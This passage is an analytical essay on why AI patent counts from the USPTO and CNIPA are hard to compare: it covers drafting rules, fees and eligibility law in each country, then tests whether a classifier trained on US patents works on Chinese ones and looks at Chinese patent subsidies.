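Even with perfect translation, Chinese and American patents would read differently, because applicants write them to satisfy different rules. Fees and formal requirements affect how many claims a patent has and what goes into each one. The law on what can be patented gives applicants reasons to mention a neural network, a processor or training data, or to leave them out. *AI Patents in the United States and China* classifies patents by their abstracts and claims, so this wording can affect its results. The paper describes examination at the two offices as broadly comparable, which doesn't rule out large differences in how the patents are worded.

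### Fees and the form of claims

An independent claim stands on its own, while a dependent claim adds detail to an earlier one. The USPTO's basic fee covers 20 claims, up to three of them independent. The basic fee in CNIPA's *Patent Fee Schedule* covers only ten, but extra claims are much cheaper than at the USPTO.

| | USPTO | CNIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered by the basic fee | 20 | 10 |
| Each extra claim | $200 | 150 yuan (a little over $20) |
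| Each independent claim after the third | $600 | No separate charge |

An application with 30 claims, three of them independent, costs an extra $2,000 in the United States and 3,000 yuan, or a little over $400, in China. Until January 18, 2025, the USPTO charged half as much for each extra claim. The surcharges start after 20 claims in the United States and after ten in China, which gives applicants a reason to stop there. Some foreign applicants may also cut claims before filing in China. Linda Liu & Partners' *Money Saving Tips for Foreign Applications Entering China* describes the surcharges on long applications as a significant burden.

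The offices also count some claims differently. A claim to "the method of any one of claims 1 to 4, wherein the camera is infrared" adds one feature to four earlier claims. CNIPA counts it as one claim, while the USPTO counts it as four under the rule described in USPTO.report's *Basic Patent Guide*. The USPTO also charges $925 for using this format. Claim counts are therefore a poor way to compare patents across the two countries.

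China also has a standard format for independent claims. Under Article 24 of its Implementing Regulations, in the translation published by the National Law Review, the first part names the invention and lists the features it shares with the closest earlier technology. The second part, which follows a phrase such as "characterized in that", lists the features that distinguish it. Applicants can use another format if this one doesn't suit the invention. American applicants may also write claims this way, but they mostly avoid it because an examiner can treat everything in the first part as something the applicant has admitted is old.

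This format can put AI terms in a claim even when the AI is not new. Suppose someone invents a better camera mount for an inspection machine that already uses a neural network. The Chinese claim might begin with "an inspection device based on a neural network" and describe the mount only after "characterized in that". A classifier that reads the whole claim could flag the patent as AI, although the new part is mechanical.

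The Chinese regulations allow one independent claim per invention, but a single application can cover several closely related inventions, such as a method and a device that carries it out. Since January 2024, CNIPA's examination guidelines have also allowed claims to a computer program product. AIPPI's *CNIPA published revised Implementing Regulations of Patent Law and Patent Examination Guidelines* notes that such claims can cover software distributed online. For example, CNIPA shows how to claim one way of removing noise from images as a method, a device, a storage medium and a program product. The four claims repeat much of the same vocabulary but belong to one patent, so allowing program product claims lengthens the text without raising the patent count.

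### Abstracts and titles

Article 26 of the Chinese regulations requires an abstract to give the invention's title, technical field and main use, as well as the problem it solves and the key points of the solution. Under the USPTO's examination manual, an abstract should be 50 to 150 words long and leave out supposed merits and speculative uses. A Chinese abstract is therefore more likely than a US one to name the invention's field, such as "artificial intelligence". That label helps a classifier if it is accurate, but could cause a false positive if the applicant uses it loosely.

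A 2010 form from CNIPA limits abstracts to 300 characters including punctuation, or roughly 170 to 200 English words. The limit does not apply to translated abstracts of international applications, so some foreign applicants' abstracts may be longer. China's State Council left the limit out of the revised regulations that took effect in January 2024, after the period the FGYZ data cover.

CNIPA relaxed its rule on titles at the same time, and says a title should normally have no more than 25 characters but can now have up to 60 if necessary. The phrase 基于卷积神经网络的 ("based on a convolutional neural network") takes up nine characters, more than a third of the normal limit. A keyword search of titles might therefore find more AI patents among applications filed from 2024 onward, even if the inventions are the same.

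### The American test for abstract ideas

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* explains the two-step test that the Supreme Court applied in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). A court first decides whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is, the court looks for an "inventive concept" in the claim's elements that turns the idea into a patentable application. The claims in *Alice* failed because they used an ordinary computer to carry out a known method of settling financial transactions through a third party.

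The USPTO applies the same test, and an example in its July 2024 guidance shows that AI terms alone do not make a claim eligible. One sample claim covers training a neural network, using it to detect anomalies in data, and outputting the results. The office considers this claim ineligible, although it names two standard training techniques, backpropagation and gradient descent. Another covers using the network to detect malicious internet traffic, then discarding the harmful data and blocking its source, and is eligible because it improves network security. American applicants therefore have a reason to add a practical result to their claims, even if that result is unrelated to AI.

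The USPTO became more receptive to AI claims in 2025. In August, it reminded examiners that a step is not a "mental process" if no human mind could practically perform it. In September, a USPTO appeals panel overturned an eligibility rejection in *Desjardins*, a case about training a model on new tasks without losing its performance on earlier ones. In December, the office issued memos on how to apply that decision and how applicants can submit evidence of eligibility.

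The courts have been stricter about generic uses of AI. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and plan television broadcasts. The court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data was not enough to make an invention eligible for a patent.

An American applicant may also have a commercial reason to avoid naming a technique. If the independent claim requires a neural network, a competitor who uses another kind of model does not infringe it. The applicant can instead write "trained model" in the independent claim and mention a neural network only in a dependent claim.

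### China's technical-solution requirement

A patent claim in China has to pass two eligibility tests. Article 25 of the patent law excludes rules and methods for mental activities, which include pure algorithms. Article 2 requires a technical solution, which must use technical means based on laws of nature to solve a technical problem. Managing IP's *Algorithmic solutions in China under amended guidelines* notes that the guidelines do not specify which features count as technical. Applicants may therefore add hardware to their claims to be safe.

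CNIPA has made three major changes to its guidelines on algorithms since 2020. The last column of the table gives their likely effects on wording, which nobody seems to have measured.

| In force from | Change | Words it may encourage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Examiners consider algorithmic and technical features together | Algorithm steps tied to a technical use |
| January 2024 | Clearer routes to eligibility for AI and big data | Processor, AI chip, neural network, a named field of use |
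| January 2026 | New AI examples on inventiveness and disclosure | Layers, connections, training steps |

AFD China, a Chinese intellectual property firm, gives the example of a method of training a general neural network with a better loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors). The method is excluded from patenting if the claim has no technical features. A claim to processing an AI model can avoid this exclusion by stating that an AI chip carries out the method. That wording might also lead a classifier to label a software invention as AI hardware.

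Applicants also benefit from saying what their data represent. Chambers' *Optimizing drafting strategies for addressing patent eligibility challenges in software inventions* explains that, under the guidelines in force since 2024, an algorithm is more likely to qualify if its data have a precise technical meaning. "Pixels of a battery image" is therefore safer than "input data". Managing IP's *Revised Chinese patent examination guidelines modify rules on computer programs* describes another route to eligibility, for analysis of big data in a specific field using methods such as clustering, regression or neural networks. Applicants therefore have a reason to name both the field and the method.

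CNIPA adopted the latest changes to its examination guidelines in September 2025 and published them in November. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) translates the new examples, including a claim for using deep learning to count ships in images. CNIPA considers this claim not inventive, because an earlier document described the same steps for counting fruit on trees, and switching to ships required no change to the model or its training. It accepts a claim for grading scrap steel, because the applicant changed the number and arrangement of the network's layers to make the grading more accurate.

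These examples encourage applicants to put details of the model in their claims, which would give a classifier more AI terms to find. The examples could also reduce the number of patents that only apply a known model to a new object. *Recentive* discourages similar patents in the United States, but on grounds of eligibility rather than inventiveness.

The 2026 guidelines also call for more detail in the description. An applicant who builds or trains a model should generally describe its necessary modules, layers or connections, along with the training steps and parameters. The added detail affects a search of full patent texts more than a classifier that uses only abstracts and claims.

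Lawyers differ on whether the rules are becoming easier to meet. Marks & Clerk's *AI inventiveness under China's amended Patent Examination Guidelines* describes the new approach to inventiveness as often stricter. *China and U.S. Signal Openness to AI Patents in the AI Race* (Sigmon and Jiang, 2025) says both countries' patent offices have adopted more flexible standards for AI. The two views are compatible because Sigmon and Jiang published on November 4, 2025, nine days before CNIPA released the new text. CNIPA may have made it easier for AI to qualify for a patent and then made it harder to show that a particular use is inventive.

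### The same invention in each style

The Shenzhen firm's crack detector could have quite different claims in each country. An American independent claim might read:

> A method comprising: receiving, by one or more processors, an image of a battery cell; generating, with a trained model, a crack score for each of a plurality of regions of the image; and causing a sorting device to remove the battery cell from a production line when any crack score exceeds a threshold.

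A dependent claim could then add that the trained model is a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images. A Chinese independent claim, in English translation, might read:

> A battery cell crack recognition method based on a convolutional neural network, comprising photographing a battery cell and inputting the image into the convolutional neural network, characterized by: forming a training data set from images marked with the positions of cracks; building the convolutional neural network with a first branch of three convolutional layers for extracting edge features and a second branch of two convolutional layers for extracting texture features; training the network with the training data set; and outputting the position of each crack with the trained network.

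| In the independent claim | American style | Chinese style |
|---|---|---|
| "Neural network" | Absent | Three times |
| "Training data" | Absent | Twice |
| Network layers | Absent | Described |
| Processor | Named | Absent |
| Result | Removes the cell | Gives the crack's position |
| Length in English | 54 words | 89 words |

Both examples exaggerate the contrast. Many American claims name neural networks, and many Chinese claims do not describe layers. But if real claims differ in this direction, a classifier would give the Chinese version a higher probability of being AI, which could change how borderline cases are classified. Reading all the claims would reduce the gap, because the American dependent claim mentions a neural network, which a search limited to the first claim would miss.

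### Does a longer claim mean a narrower patent?

Economists often use the number of words in an independent claim as a rough measure of a patent's scope, on the assumption that longer claims are narrower. A claim covers only products or methods that have every feature it lists. If a claim requires features A and B, adding feature C can only reduce what it covers or leave it the same:

A ∩ B ∩ C ⊆ A ∩ B

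However, extra words do not always add a requirement. Changing "a camera" to "a camera, scanner or X-ray detector" makes a claim longer and broader. Length is also a less reliable guide to breadth when claims list different features. The American crack-detection claim is shorter and covers any type of trained model, but only if a device removes the faulty cell. A competitor who used the two-branch network to show cracks on a screen could infringe the longer Chinese claim but not the American one.

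Word counts are even less reliable across languages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the count depends on how software divides the text. 卷积神经网络 ("convolutional neural network") could count as one word or three, and counting characters would give six. Counting words in an English translation makes the result depend on the translator's style.

Drafting rules also differ. In China, an independent claim must include all the technical features needed to solve the problem, and the standard format puts known features first. The 2026 guidelines may discourage some padding of claims with irrelevant features. In one example, an applicant tries to save a claim to a better camera shutter by adding the shape of the housing and the position of the battery compartment. CNIPA explains that these features do not make the claim inventive because they are unrelated to the shutter problem.

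It is better to compare a claim's length with that of other claims from the same office, year and technical field. A Chinese claim longer than 80% of those claims is probably narrow by Chinese standards, but it may not be as narrow as an American claim at the same rank. An analyst could also measure the percentage by which claims lengthen between application and grant. If Chinese claims grew from 200 characters to 300 and American claims from 100 words to 130, the increases of 50% and 30% would be easier to compare than the lengths.

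### One invention, several patents

The United States gives applicants more ways than China does to obtain several patents from one original application. If an application covers more than one invention, the examiner can require the applicant to choose one, and the applicant can pursue the others in divisional applications. An applicant can also file a continuation, which uses the same description with new claims, while an earlier application in the chain is still pending. Each successful continuation becomes another patent, but it normally expires 20 years after the first filing.

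China has divisional applications but no equivalent of the American continuation. Under Articles 48 and 60 of the Implementing Regulations, an applicant whose application contains several inventions can divide it until two months after receiving notice that CNIPA will grant the patent. The new application keeps the original filing date but cannot add new material. CNIPA normally applies the original application's deadline to any further divisions, so a chain of applications usually ends sooner than it could in the United States.

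If the Shenzhen firm obtained one patent in China and an original patent plus two continuations in the United States, a count of grants by office would give China one and the United States three. A family count would normally give one family in total.

Continuations certainly raise the American count of grants, but how much they raise the AI totals is unclear. If, for example, continuations and divisionals made up 25% of American AI grants and divisionals made up 5% of Chinese ones, removing them from the 2023 FGYZ totals would raise China's lead from 3.8:1 to about 4.8:1.

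Chinese eligibility rules may in some cases lead applicants to split one invention into several patents. Portnov (2024), in *AI Patent Eligibility*, suggests that applicants in China consider limiting a general AI method to one field of use and covering other fields through divisional applications. A training method for both speech and images could then become two Chinese patents but only one American patent. It could also be classified under speech and vision in China but only under machine learning in the United States.

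### What happens to the same inventions at both offices?

Portnov, an American patent attorney, compared AI applications filed at the USPTO from 2015 to 2019 with applications from the same patent families at CNIPA. His results date from about January 2024, when he published them.

| Office | Granted | Pending | Abandoned | Granted, as a share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | 66% | 12% | 22% | 75.1% |
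| CNIPA | 52% | 34% | 14% | 78.2% |

For every 100 applications in each group, the USPTO had granted 66 patents and CNIPA 52. CNIPA's figure was lower because it decided applications more slowly, not because it granted a smaller share of those it decided. If pending applications are granted at the same rates as decided ones, the final figures will be about 75 for the USPTO and 79 for CNIPA.

This weakens Portnov's argument that AI inventions are harder to patent in China, although he also bases it on his own experience of inconsistent examiners. The sample includes only inventions filed in both countries, so it provides little evidence about the much larger number filed only in China. It also leaves out applicants who expected a refusal and never filed.

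About 48% of the American applications received at least one eligibility rejection, but 71% of the decided cases in that group ended in a patent. The overall rate was 75.1%, so the rate for the other applications was probably about 79%. If eligibility rejections caused the whole difference, they prevented patents in only about 4% of all cases. They may have changed the wording of many more, because applicants often amend their claims to overcome a rejection.

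Portnov compared outcomes but not claim text. No published study seems to compare the wording of claims to the same AI inventions at both offices, so the effect of drafting rules on AI vocabulary is plausible but unmeasured.

The effect of China's guideline changes on the number of grants is also uncertain. The 2020 revision took effect in the year China overtook the United States in the FGYZ data. But AI's share of Chinese patents had been rising since at least 2014, so the revision may have added to that growth but could not have started it. The changes of 2024 and 2026 came too late to affect the FGYZ totals, which end in 2023.

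## Does a classifier trained on US patents work on Chinese ones?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the FGYZ classifier's accuracy on Chinese patents. Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu checked it indirectly in three ways, and the results suggest that AI is much more common among the Chinese patents the classifier flags than among the rest. These checks don't measure how many of the flagged patents are AI, or how many AI patents the classifier missed. China's lead in AI grants at its own office is big enough that it would remain even with large errors of either kind, but the finding that AI makes up nearly the same share of patents in both countries could easily be wrong.

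### What changes between the two offices

Classifier transfer means using a classifier on documents from a different system or language than those it was trained on. FGYZ was trained on US patents that USPTO researchers had collected for the AIPD, and its published precision of 97% and recall of 91% were measured on other patents of the same kind. Those scores would hold for Chinese patents only if the classifier correctly identified the same proportion of AI patents, wrongly flagged the same proportion of other patents, and AI patents made up about the same share of all patents.

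Translation and drafting habits both change the wording, which could make the classifier flag too many Chinese patents or too few. Some differences between offices follow regular patterns. Le, Nonaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Cross-Lingual Multi-Jurisdiction Patent Drafting*, linked Japanese and American records for 884,179 patent families and tested how well software could turn the claims from one office into plausible claims for the other. Commercial machine translation only partly succeeded, and models trained on the linked claims did best. Japan's drafting rules differ from China's, but the result shows that even a good translation can read differently from a patent written for the USPTO.

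The mix of technologies affects the classifier's accuracy even if the wording doesn't change. In its US test, FGYZ found every vision patent but only 84% of AI hardware patents. At those rates, overall recall would be 92% for a country whose AI patents were split evenly between the two fields, and 87% for one with 80% in hardware. The mix of non-AI patents also matters, since the classifier has more chances for false positives in a country that patents many motor controllers than in one that patents many drugs.

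### The classifier is confident, but is it right?

As a first check, Fang and his co-authors compared the probabilities that the classifier gave to the Chinese patents it labeled AI with those it gave to the patents it labeled non-AI. The two sets of probabilities were clearly separate in every field except evolutionary computation, which the team leaves out of its counts. The separation was sharpest in established fields such as machine learning, vision and speech.

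The classifier labels a patent AI when its probability is above 50%, so the patents labeled AI must score higher than the others. The check also shows that few patents score near 50%, but this means only that the classifier is confident, not that its labels are correct.

The team made a similar comparison for US patents but grouped them by their true labels, so a non-AI patent with a score of 99% would have stood out as a mistake. The Chinese patents had no true labels, so the same mistake would put the patent in the AI group and make the separation look better. The two versions of the AIPD often disagreed while one of them gave a near-certain score, so confident mistakes are a real possibility.

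### Citations to American AI patents

The second check rests on the idea that AI inventions build on other AI inventions. If FGYZ works in China, the Chinese patents it flags should cite American AI patents unusually often. The team measured this with the same ratio it had used to compare classifiers on US patents, but counted only citations that cross the border. For Chinese AI patents, the ratio becomes:

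R(Chinese AI → US AI) = US AI's share of Chinese AI patents' citations to US patents ÷ US AI's share of all US patents

As before, an R above 1 means more citations than chance would predict. For US patents, the team averaged the ratios for both directions of citation, but it is unclear whether it did so here. The description of the results refers to the two-way measure but limits the data to citations from China to the United States, so the published values are probably one-way ratios.

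In every field, Chinese patents flagged as AI had stronger links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents did, and weaker links to American non-AI patents. In natural language processing, machine learning and speech, the links to American AI patents were several times as strong.

A classifier with mediocre precision would produce the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of US patents are AI. Real Chinese AI patents send 60% of their American citations to those patents, which gives an R of 6, and other Chinese patents send 5%, which gives an R of 0.5. Suppose also that every Chinese patent makes the same number of American citations, and that 2% of the unflagged patents are AI patents that the classifier missed. R for any group is then an average of the two values, weighted by how much real AI the group contains:

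| Group of Chinese patents | Share that really are AI | R to US AI | R to US non-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, excellent classifier | 95% | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Flagged, fair classifier | 75% | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Flagged, weak classifier | 50% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Flagged, poor classifier | 30% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Not flagged | 2% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Even the poor classifier passes the test, although seven out of ten patents it flags are mistakes. The patents it flags have links to American AI more than three times as strong as those of the patents it doesn't flag, and their links to everything else are weaker.

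The check is no better at detecting AI patents that the classifier misses. If 20% of Chinese patents are AI patents and the classifier finds only half of them, the unflagged group is about 11% AI and its R rises to 1.1. If 95% of the flagged patents are AI patents, their R would still be five times as high.

The benchmark weakens the check further. When the team compared FGYZ with the AIPD on US patents, its benchmark was the set that both classifiers flagged. The Chinese check uses every US patent that FGYZ flags, so FGYZ's own labels decide which US patents count as AI. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford University center on China's economy, calls these "known" US AI patents and reports that the validations "pass cleanly". But if FGYZ wrongly flags ordinary temperature controllers in both countries, and the Chinese controllers cite the American ones,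 its mistakes will improve the result.

The check can use only Chinese patents that cite American ones, so the results describe only those patents. The number of these citations also depends on citation practices, which differ between the two offices.

### Shared vocabulary

The third check compares words. The team first gave each word a weight, based on how rare it is in US patents that FGYZ does not flag:

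weight of a word = log(total words in US non-AI patents ÷ (times the word appears there + 1))

It then multiplied the weight by the word's share of all the words in a group of patents, which gives the word a score for that group. To compare two groups, it multiplied each word's two scores together and added up the results:

similarity of A and B = sum over all words of (score in A × score in B)

Chinese patents flagged as AI were more similar to American AI patents than other Chinese patents were, in every field, and less similar to American non-AI patents.

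Rare technical words may count for less in this measure than expected. Suppose the US non-AI patents contain a billion words, among which "data" appears ten million times and "neural" a thousand times. "Neural" is 10,000 times rarer but gets only three times the weight (6 instead of 2, with logarithms to base 10). If "data" makes up 1% of the words in both groups of AI patents and "neural" makes up 0.1%, "data" adds 0.0004 to the similarity, about 11 times as much as the 0.000036 from "neural". A flagged group with many ordinary data-processing patents could therefore still score as very similar to US AI patents.

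The check is also circular in the same way as the vocabulary test on US patents. As with citations, a group that mixed AI and non-AI patents would pass as long as it contained much more AI than the rest.

FGYZ assigns 49% of its Chinese AI patents to two or more fields, compared with 46% of its American ones. If a quarter of the Chinese patents were false positives, each flagged by only one field's classifier, and the rest overlapped as much as the American patents do, the Chinese figure would be about 35%. The actual figure is mildly reassuring evidence against large numbers of such errors, but it doesn't rule out a translation habit or a fashionable phrase that triggers several classifiers at once.

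Fang and his co-authors conclude in their abstract that the classifier "generalizes well to Chinese patents". Their June 2026 summary repeats the claim but reports no new test. The three checks make it very unlikely that FGYZ fails completely in China, but they can't distinguish a precision of 95% from one of 60%, and the paper reports no precision or recall measured on Chinese patents labeled by people.

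### How much accuracy do classifiers usually lose?

A classifier's accuracy can fall a long way even when the country and language stay the same. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (Gong, Zou and colleagues, 2025), another account of the DeepInnovationAI dataset, reports that its final classifier had a precision of 96.3% on test patents with automatic labels but 80.7% on patents that people labeled. FGYZ's US scores also rely on labels from searches and random sampling, so a similar drop is possible even on US patents.

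Studies of patent search suggest that translated Chinese patents need not be especially difficult for software. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) compared 22 language models on finding related patents, and for most of them, searches starting from Chinese patents were among the most successful. Chinese patents made up 41% of the collection, which may have helped. Performance varied more from country to country for models trained mainly on English than for multilingual ones. This is a reason for caution about FGYZ, which builds on an English model.

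Djemmal, Zuo and colleagues (2026) come closer to the FGYZ setting in *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* because all their texts are in English, either original or translated. They trained a search model on both kinds of text and tested it on 10,000 patents from 12 filing jurisdictions. In every jurisdiction, it beat the other models they tested, including one 23 times its size. They also trained it on patent citations, so the translated text may not explain the gain. FGYZ's developers could still try this approach by adding translated, labeled Chinese patents to the training data.

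Losses in performance are easier to see when a model has to work in a language it was not trained on for the task. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trained models to sort the sentences of research papers into categories, then tested them in other languages. One model's average F1 was 0.611 within a language and 0.525 across languages. Going from Japanese to Chinese gave 0.642, but going from Chinese to Japanese gave only 0.451. A good result for one pair of languages is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will work on another pair, or even on the same pair reversed.

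Searches of chemical patents show a similar loss across languages. In *ChemCLIR-Bench*, one model typically ranked the matching document in another language about five times further down the results than the match in the same language, for instance tenth instead of second. FGYZ avoids this problem by using English text for every patent, but its results depend on the translation.

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), researchers at CSET, were more cautious about the same kind of transfer when they counted AI research papers in *Identifying AI Research*. Their English classifier had 89% precision and 87% recall on papers like those it was trained on, but they recommend using it only on English text and searching Chinese text with Chinese keywords. They give no precision or recall for their full collection of 72 million papers because they had no correct labels to check against.

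They also compared four ways of finding AI papers in that collection. Papers with an author at an American institution made up 13% or 14% of the AI papers found by each method, while those with an author at a Chinese institution made up between 35% and 44%, depending on the method.

Another option is to build a separate model for each language. Toney-Wails and Dunham (2022) did this for English and Chinese papers in *Multi-label Classification of Scientific Research Documents Across Domains and Languages*, using Wikipedia articles in each language to define the fields. Machine learning ranked second among computer science subfields in the English papers but was not in the top five in the Chinese ones. Without labeled papers, nobody can tell whether Chinese-language research has a different focus or the two models identify machine learning papers differently. The same problem arises when comparing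 Chinese and American patents by AI field.

None of this evidence establishes FGYZ's precision in China. But 75% is worth taking seriously, because DeepInnovationAI's classifier scored about 16 points lower just from switching to expert labels.

### How wrong could the Chinese count be?

The correction formula from the discussion of US accuracy, true count = flagged count × precision ÷ recall, shows how much such errors would matter. Applied to both countries, it gives:

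true ratio = measured ratio × (Chinese precision ÷ Chinese recall) ÷ (US precision ÷ US recall)

If the classifier is equally accurate in both countries, the errors cancel and the ratio for 2023 stays at 3.8. To show the effect of a difference in accuracy, the table varies the Chinese scores and keeps the US ones as published, which gives about 51,200 American AI patents, or 22.5% of the US total.

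| Chinese precision | Chinese recall | Corrected Chinese count | China ÷ US | AI share of Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 70% | 254,000 | 5.0 | 28.4% |
| 97% | 91.3% (same as US) | 194,700 | 3.8 | 21.7% |
| 75% | 90% | 152,800 | 3.0 | 17.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 101,800 | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| 25% | 90% | 50,900 | 1.0 | 5.7% |

China's lead in AI patents would disappear only if about three out of four Chinese patents flagged as AI were misclassified. The lead would be larger than the counts show if the classifier's errors were mainly real AI patents missed because of translation.

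Some American patents seem to be missing from the 2023 data. Scaling both countries to their official totals corrects for this and lowers the ratio of Chinese to American patents to 2.9, before any adjustment for accuracy. The ratio falls to about 2.3 if the classifier's precision on Chinese patents is 75%, and to about 1.5 if it is 50%. The two countries would be level at about 33%, so China leads at its own office unless the classifier does extremely badly there. The size of that lead could be anything from modest to very large.

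The AI shares are much more sensitive to classification errors. *AI Patents in the United States and China* puts them at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States and describes them as having converged. If the classifier's precision on Chinese patents were 75%, the shares would be about 17% in China and 22.5% in the United States. If its recall on Chinese patents were 70%, with no loss of precision, China would be ahead by about six points. The reported gap of less than one point means little because plausible errors could move one country's share by five points or more.

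To have a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 6% of the Chinese patents that are not AI. The US test implies that all seven classifiers together wrongly flag between 2.5% and 5.1% of clearly unrelated patents, so 6% isn't far outside that range. The classifier would have to wrongly flag about 12% for a precision of 50%, and about 16% for a tie.

The early Chinese data suggest a lower false-alarm rate. In 2014, FGYZ flagged only 3% of Chinese patents as AI, so even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate was at most about 3%. If the rate was also 3% in 2023 and recall was 90%, precision would be about 88% and China's lead about 3.5 to 1.

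Precision could have fallen to 75% only if the false-alarm rate at least doubled in nine years. That could have happened if manufacturers began describing ordinary appliances as intelligent, or if the database changed its translations. American precision on ordinary patents may also be well below 97%, in which case the ratio would move back up toward 3.8.

### Designing a proper test

A proper test would have people read a random sample of patents from each office and compare their labels with the classifier's. Most of the effort would go into finding the AI patents that the classifier missed, because it left about 712,000 Chinese patents unflagged in 2023 and a simple random sample would contain few of the missed ones.

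Stratified sampling helps. The analyst groups the patents by the highest probability that any of the seven classifiers gave each one, then draws a separate random sample from each group. The table shows how this might work for the Chinese patents of 2023. The size of the middle group and all the results are invented.

| Highest score | Patents | Read | Found to be AI | Estimated AI patents in group |
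|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more (flagged) | 183,302 | 400 | 300 | 137,500 |
| 5% to 50% | 30,000 | 400 | 120 | 9,000 |
| Under 5% | 682,186 | 1,200 | 12 | 6,800 |
| All | 895,488 | 2,000 | 432 | 153,300 |

Precision is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Recall is 137,500 out of 153,300, or about 90%. Dividing the 432 AI patents in the sample by 2,000 would not give the overall share of AI patents, because the analyst read a much larger fraction of the middle group than of the others. Erana and Finlayson deliberately labeled US patents that were hard for a model to classify. This is a good way to train and challenge a classifier, but a sample of only difficult patents would not give its overall accuracy.

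For a group with N patents, of which the analyst reads n and finds a share p to be AI, the 95% confidence interval for the total is:

estimated total ± 1.96 × √(sum over groups of N² × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The estimate here is 153,300, plus or minus about 8,800. With a simple random sample of 2,000 patents, the margin would be about 14,800. Precision is estimated to within about four percentage points, and recall to within about two and a half.

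The lowest-scoring group is so large that it requires reading the most patents. Each AI patent found there represents about 570 others, so finding a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimated recall.

With an equally precise sample of US patents, a ratio of 3.0 would have an interval of roughly 2.8 to 3.2. China's AI share would be accurate to within about one percentage point, enough to distinguish 17% from 22.5%.

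The classifier should get the same English translations used for the original count, but the people labeling the patents should read them in Chinese. If they read the translations, they might miss the same patents as the classifier, and errors caused by translation would not show up in the test. Two people should label each patent, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them should see the classifier's scores.

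The hardest part is making "AI" mean the same thing to both teams. The gap between the USPTO's three reviewers was far wider than any of the intervals above. If the Chinese team labeled patents as AI more readily than the American team, the test would show a difference between the countries that was due to the readers. A written definition with worked examples would help. Bilingual readers could also label a few hundred patents from both offices, so the analyst could measure how much the teams' standards differ and adjust for it.

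Reading 4,000 patents twice is a manageable amount of work. It would take one person about 1,300 hours, or eight months, if each reading takes ten minutes. GPT-4 had a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 91.9% on the patents that experts labeled for Gong and colleagues, so a language model could do a first pass on a much larger sample, with people checking enough of its answers to correct for its mistakes.

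## Do more Chinese AI patents mean more, or more valuable, inventions?

China's lead in AI patents doesn't necessarily mean it leads in AI inventions. Subsidies and targets led Chinese applicants to file many patents of little value. Other evidence suggests that the average Chinese patent has improved since about 2010, but very little of that evidence concerns AI.

Even without subsidies, a count would be a poor guide to value, because a small share of patents usually accounts for most of the total value. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI patents, of which ten are worth $10 million each and the rest $10,000 each. Another 990 patents worth $10,000 each would nearly double the count but add only 9% to the total value.

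### Reasons to file a weak patent

Many Chinese local governments used to pay applicants for filing a patent application, getting a patent granted, or both. If a city paid an applicant 8,000 yuan for a patent that cost 6,000 yuan to obtain, the applicant made 2,000 yuan even if nobody used the invention.

Local officials wanted high patent counts because they had targets to meet and competed with other officials. Chen, Dai and colleagues found that patent applications in Chinese cities surge at the end of the year, and that the surge is largest in cities lagging behind others in their province. They conclude that competition for promotion drives the surge and that growth targets make it worse. Universities and state-owned companies also had targets, and their researchers could use patents to support a case for promotion.

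Some Chinese companies filed patents to pay less tax. *Mild Government Failure* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines InnoCom, China's largest subsidy program for industrial innovation. InnoCom cuts a qualifying company's corporate income tax rate by ten percentage points, according to a passage quoted on the blog of the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an American free-market group. Companies present recent patents as proof that they can innovate, and reviewing officials can count the patents but may not be able to judge their quality. After a policy change in 2008, companies with fewer than six patents rushed to reach the number they needed, according to another passage, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *A New Study of Industrial Policy* (2023). A rising share of their new patents appeared to be of low quality.

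Companies could also buy the patents they needed. An earlier version of the study, *Losses from Trade* (2022), describes how firms that did not qualify for the tax cut could produce low-quality patents and sell them to firms that did. Wei and his co-authors estimate that the program returned −19.7%, but would have returned 7.8% if officials could tell good patents from bad ones.

### What the subsidies changed

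Most studies find that subsidies increased filings and lowered quality. In *What Can Explain the Chinese Patent Explosion?*, Eberhardt, Helmers and Yu matched patents to 374,000 manufacturing firms. A few companies in information and communication technology did most of the patenting, and their growing research budgets explained part of the increase. But the paper attributes the surge in filings at the Chinese patent office in the early 2000s mainly to other causes, including subsidies.

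The effect of patent subsidies depends on what a government pays for. Dang and Motohashi found in *Patent statistics* that subsidies for filing fees encouraged weak applications, so examiners granted a smaller share of applications. Rewards for granted patents raised the grant rate but produced patents with narrower claims. *AI Patents in the United States and China* counts only grants, which therefore removes only some of the distortion from subsidies.

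Patent targets had similar effects. *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (China IPR, 2021), a co-author's summary of a 2021 *Nature Biotechnology* article, concludes that government directives led Chinese applicants to game the system. Patents filed near the end of the year later received fewer citations, which suggests that the rush brought in weaker inventions. *Haste Makes Waste* uses an economic model to estimate that paying for patents by number cut China's yearly productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points.

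*Could government lead the way?* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2021) reached a more favorable conclusion about subsidies. It compared Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality, although both effects faded over time. Subsidies may have helped some inventors who could not otherwise afford a patent and attracted others who only wanted the money.

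None of these studies looks at AI patents separately, and most of their evidence comes from before the AI boom. They make it likely that the Chinese AI total includes subsidized patents of little value, but they can't show how many.

### The end of subsidies

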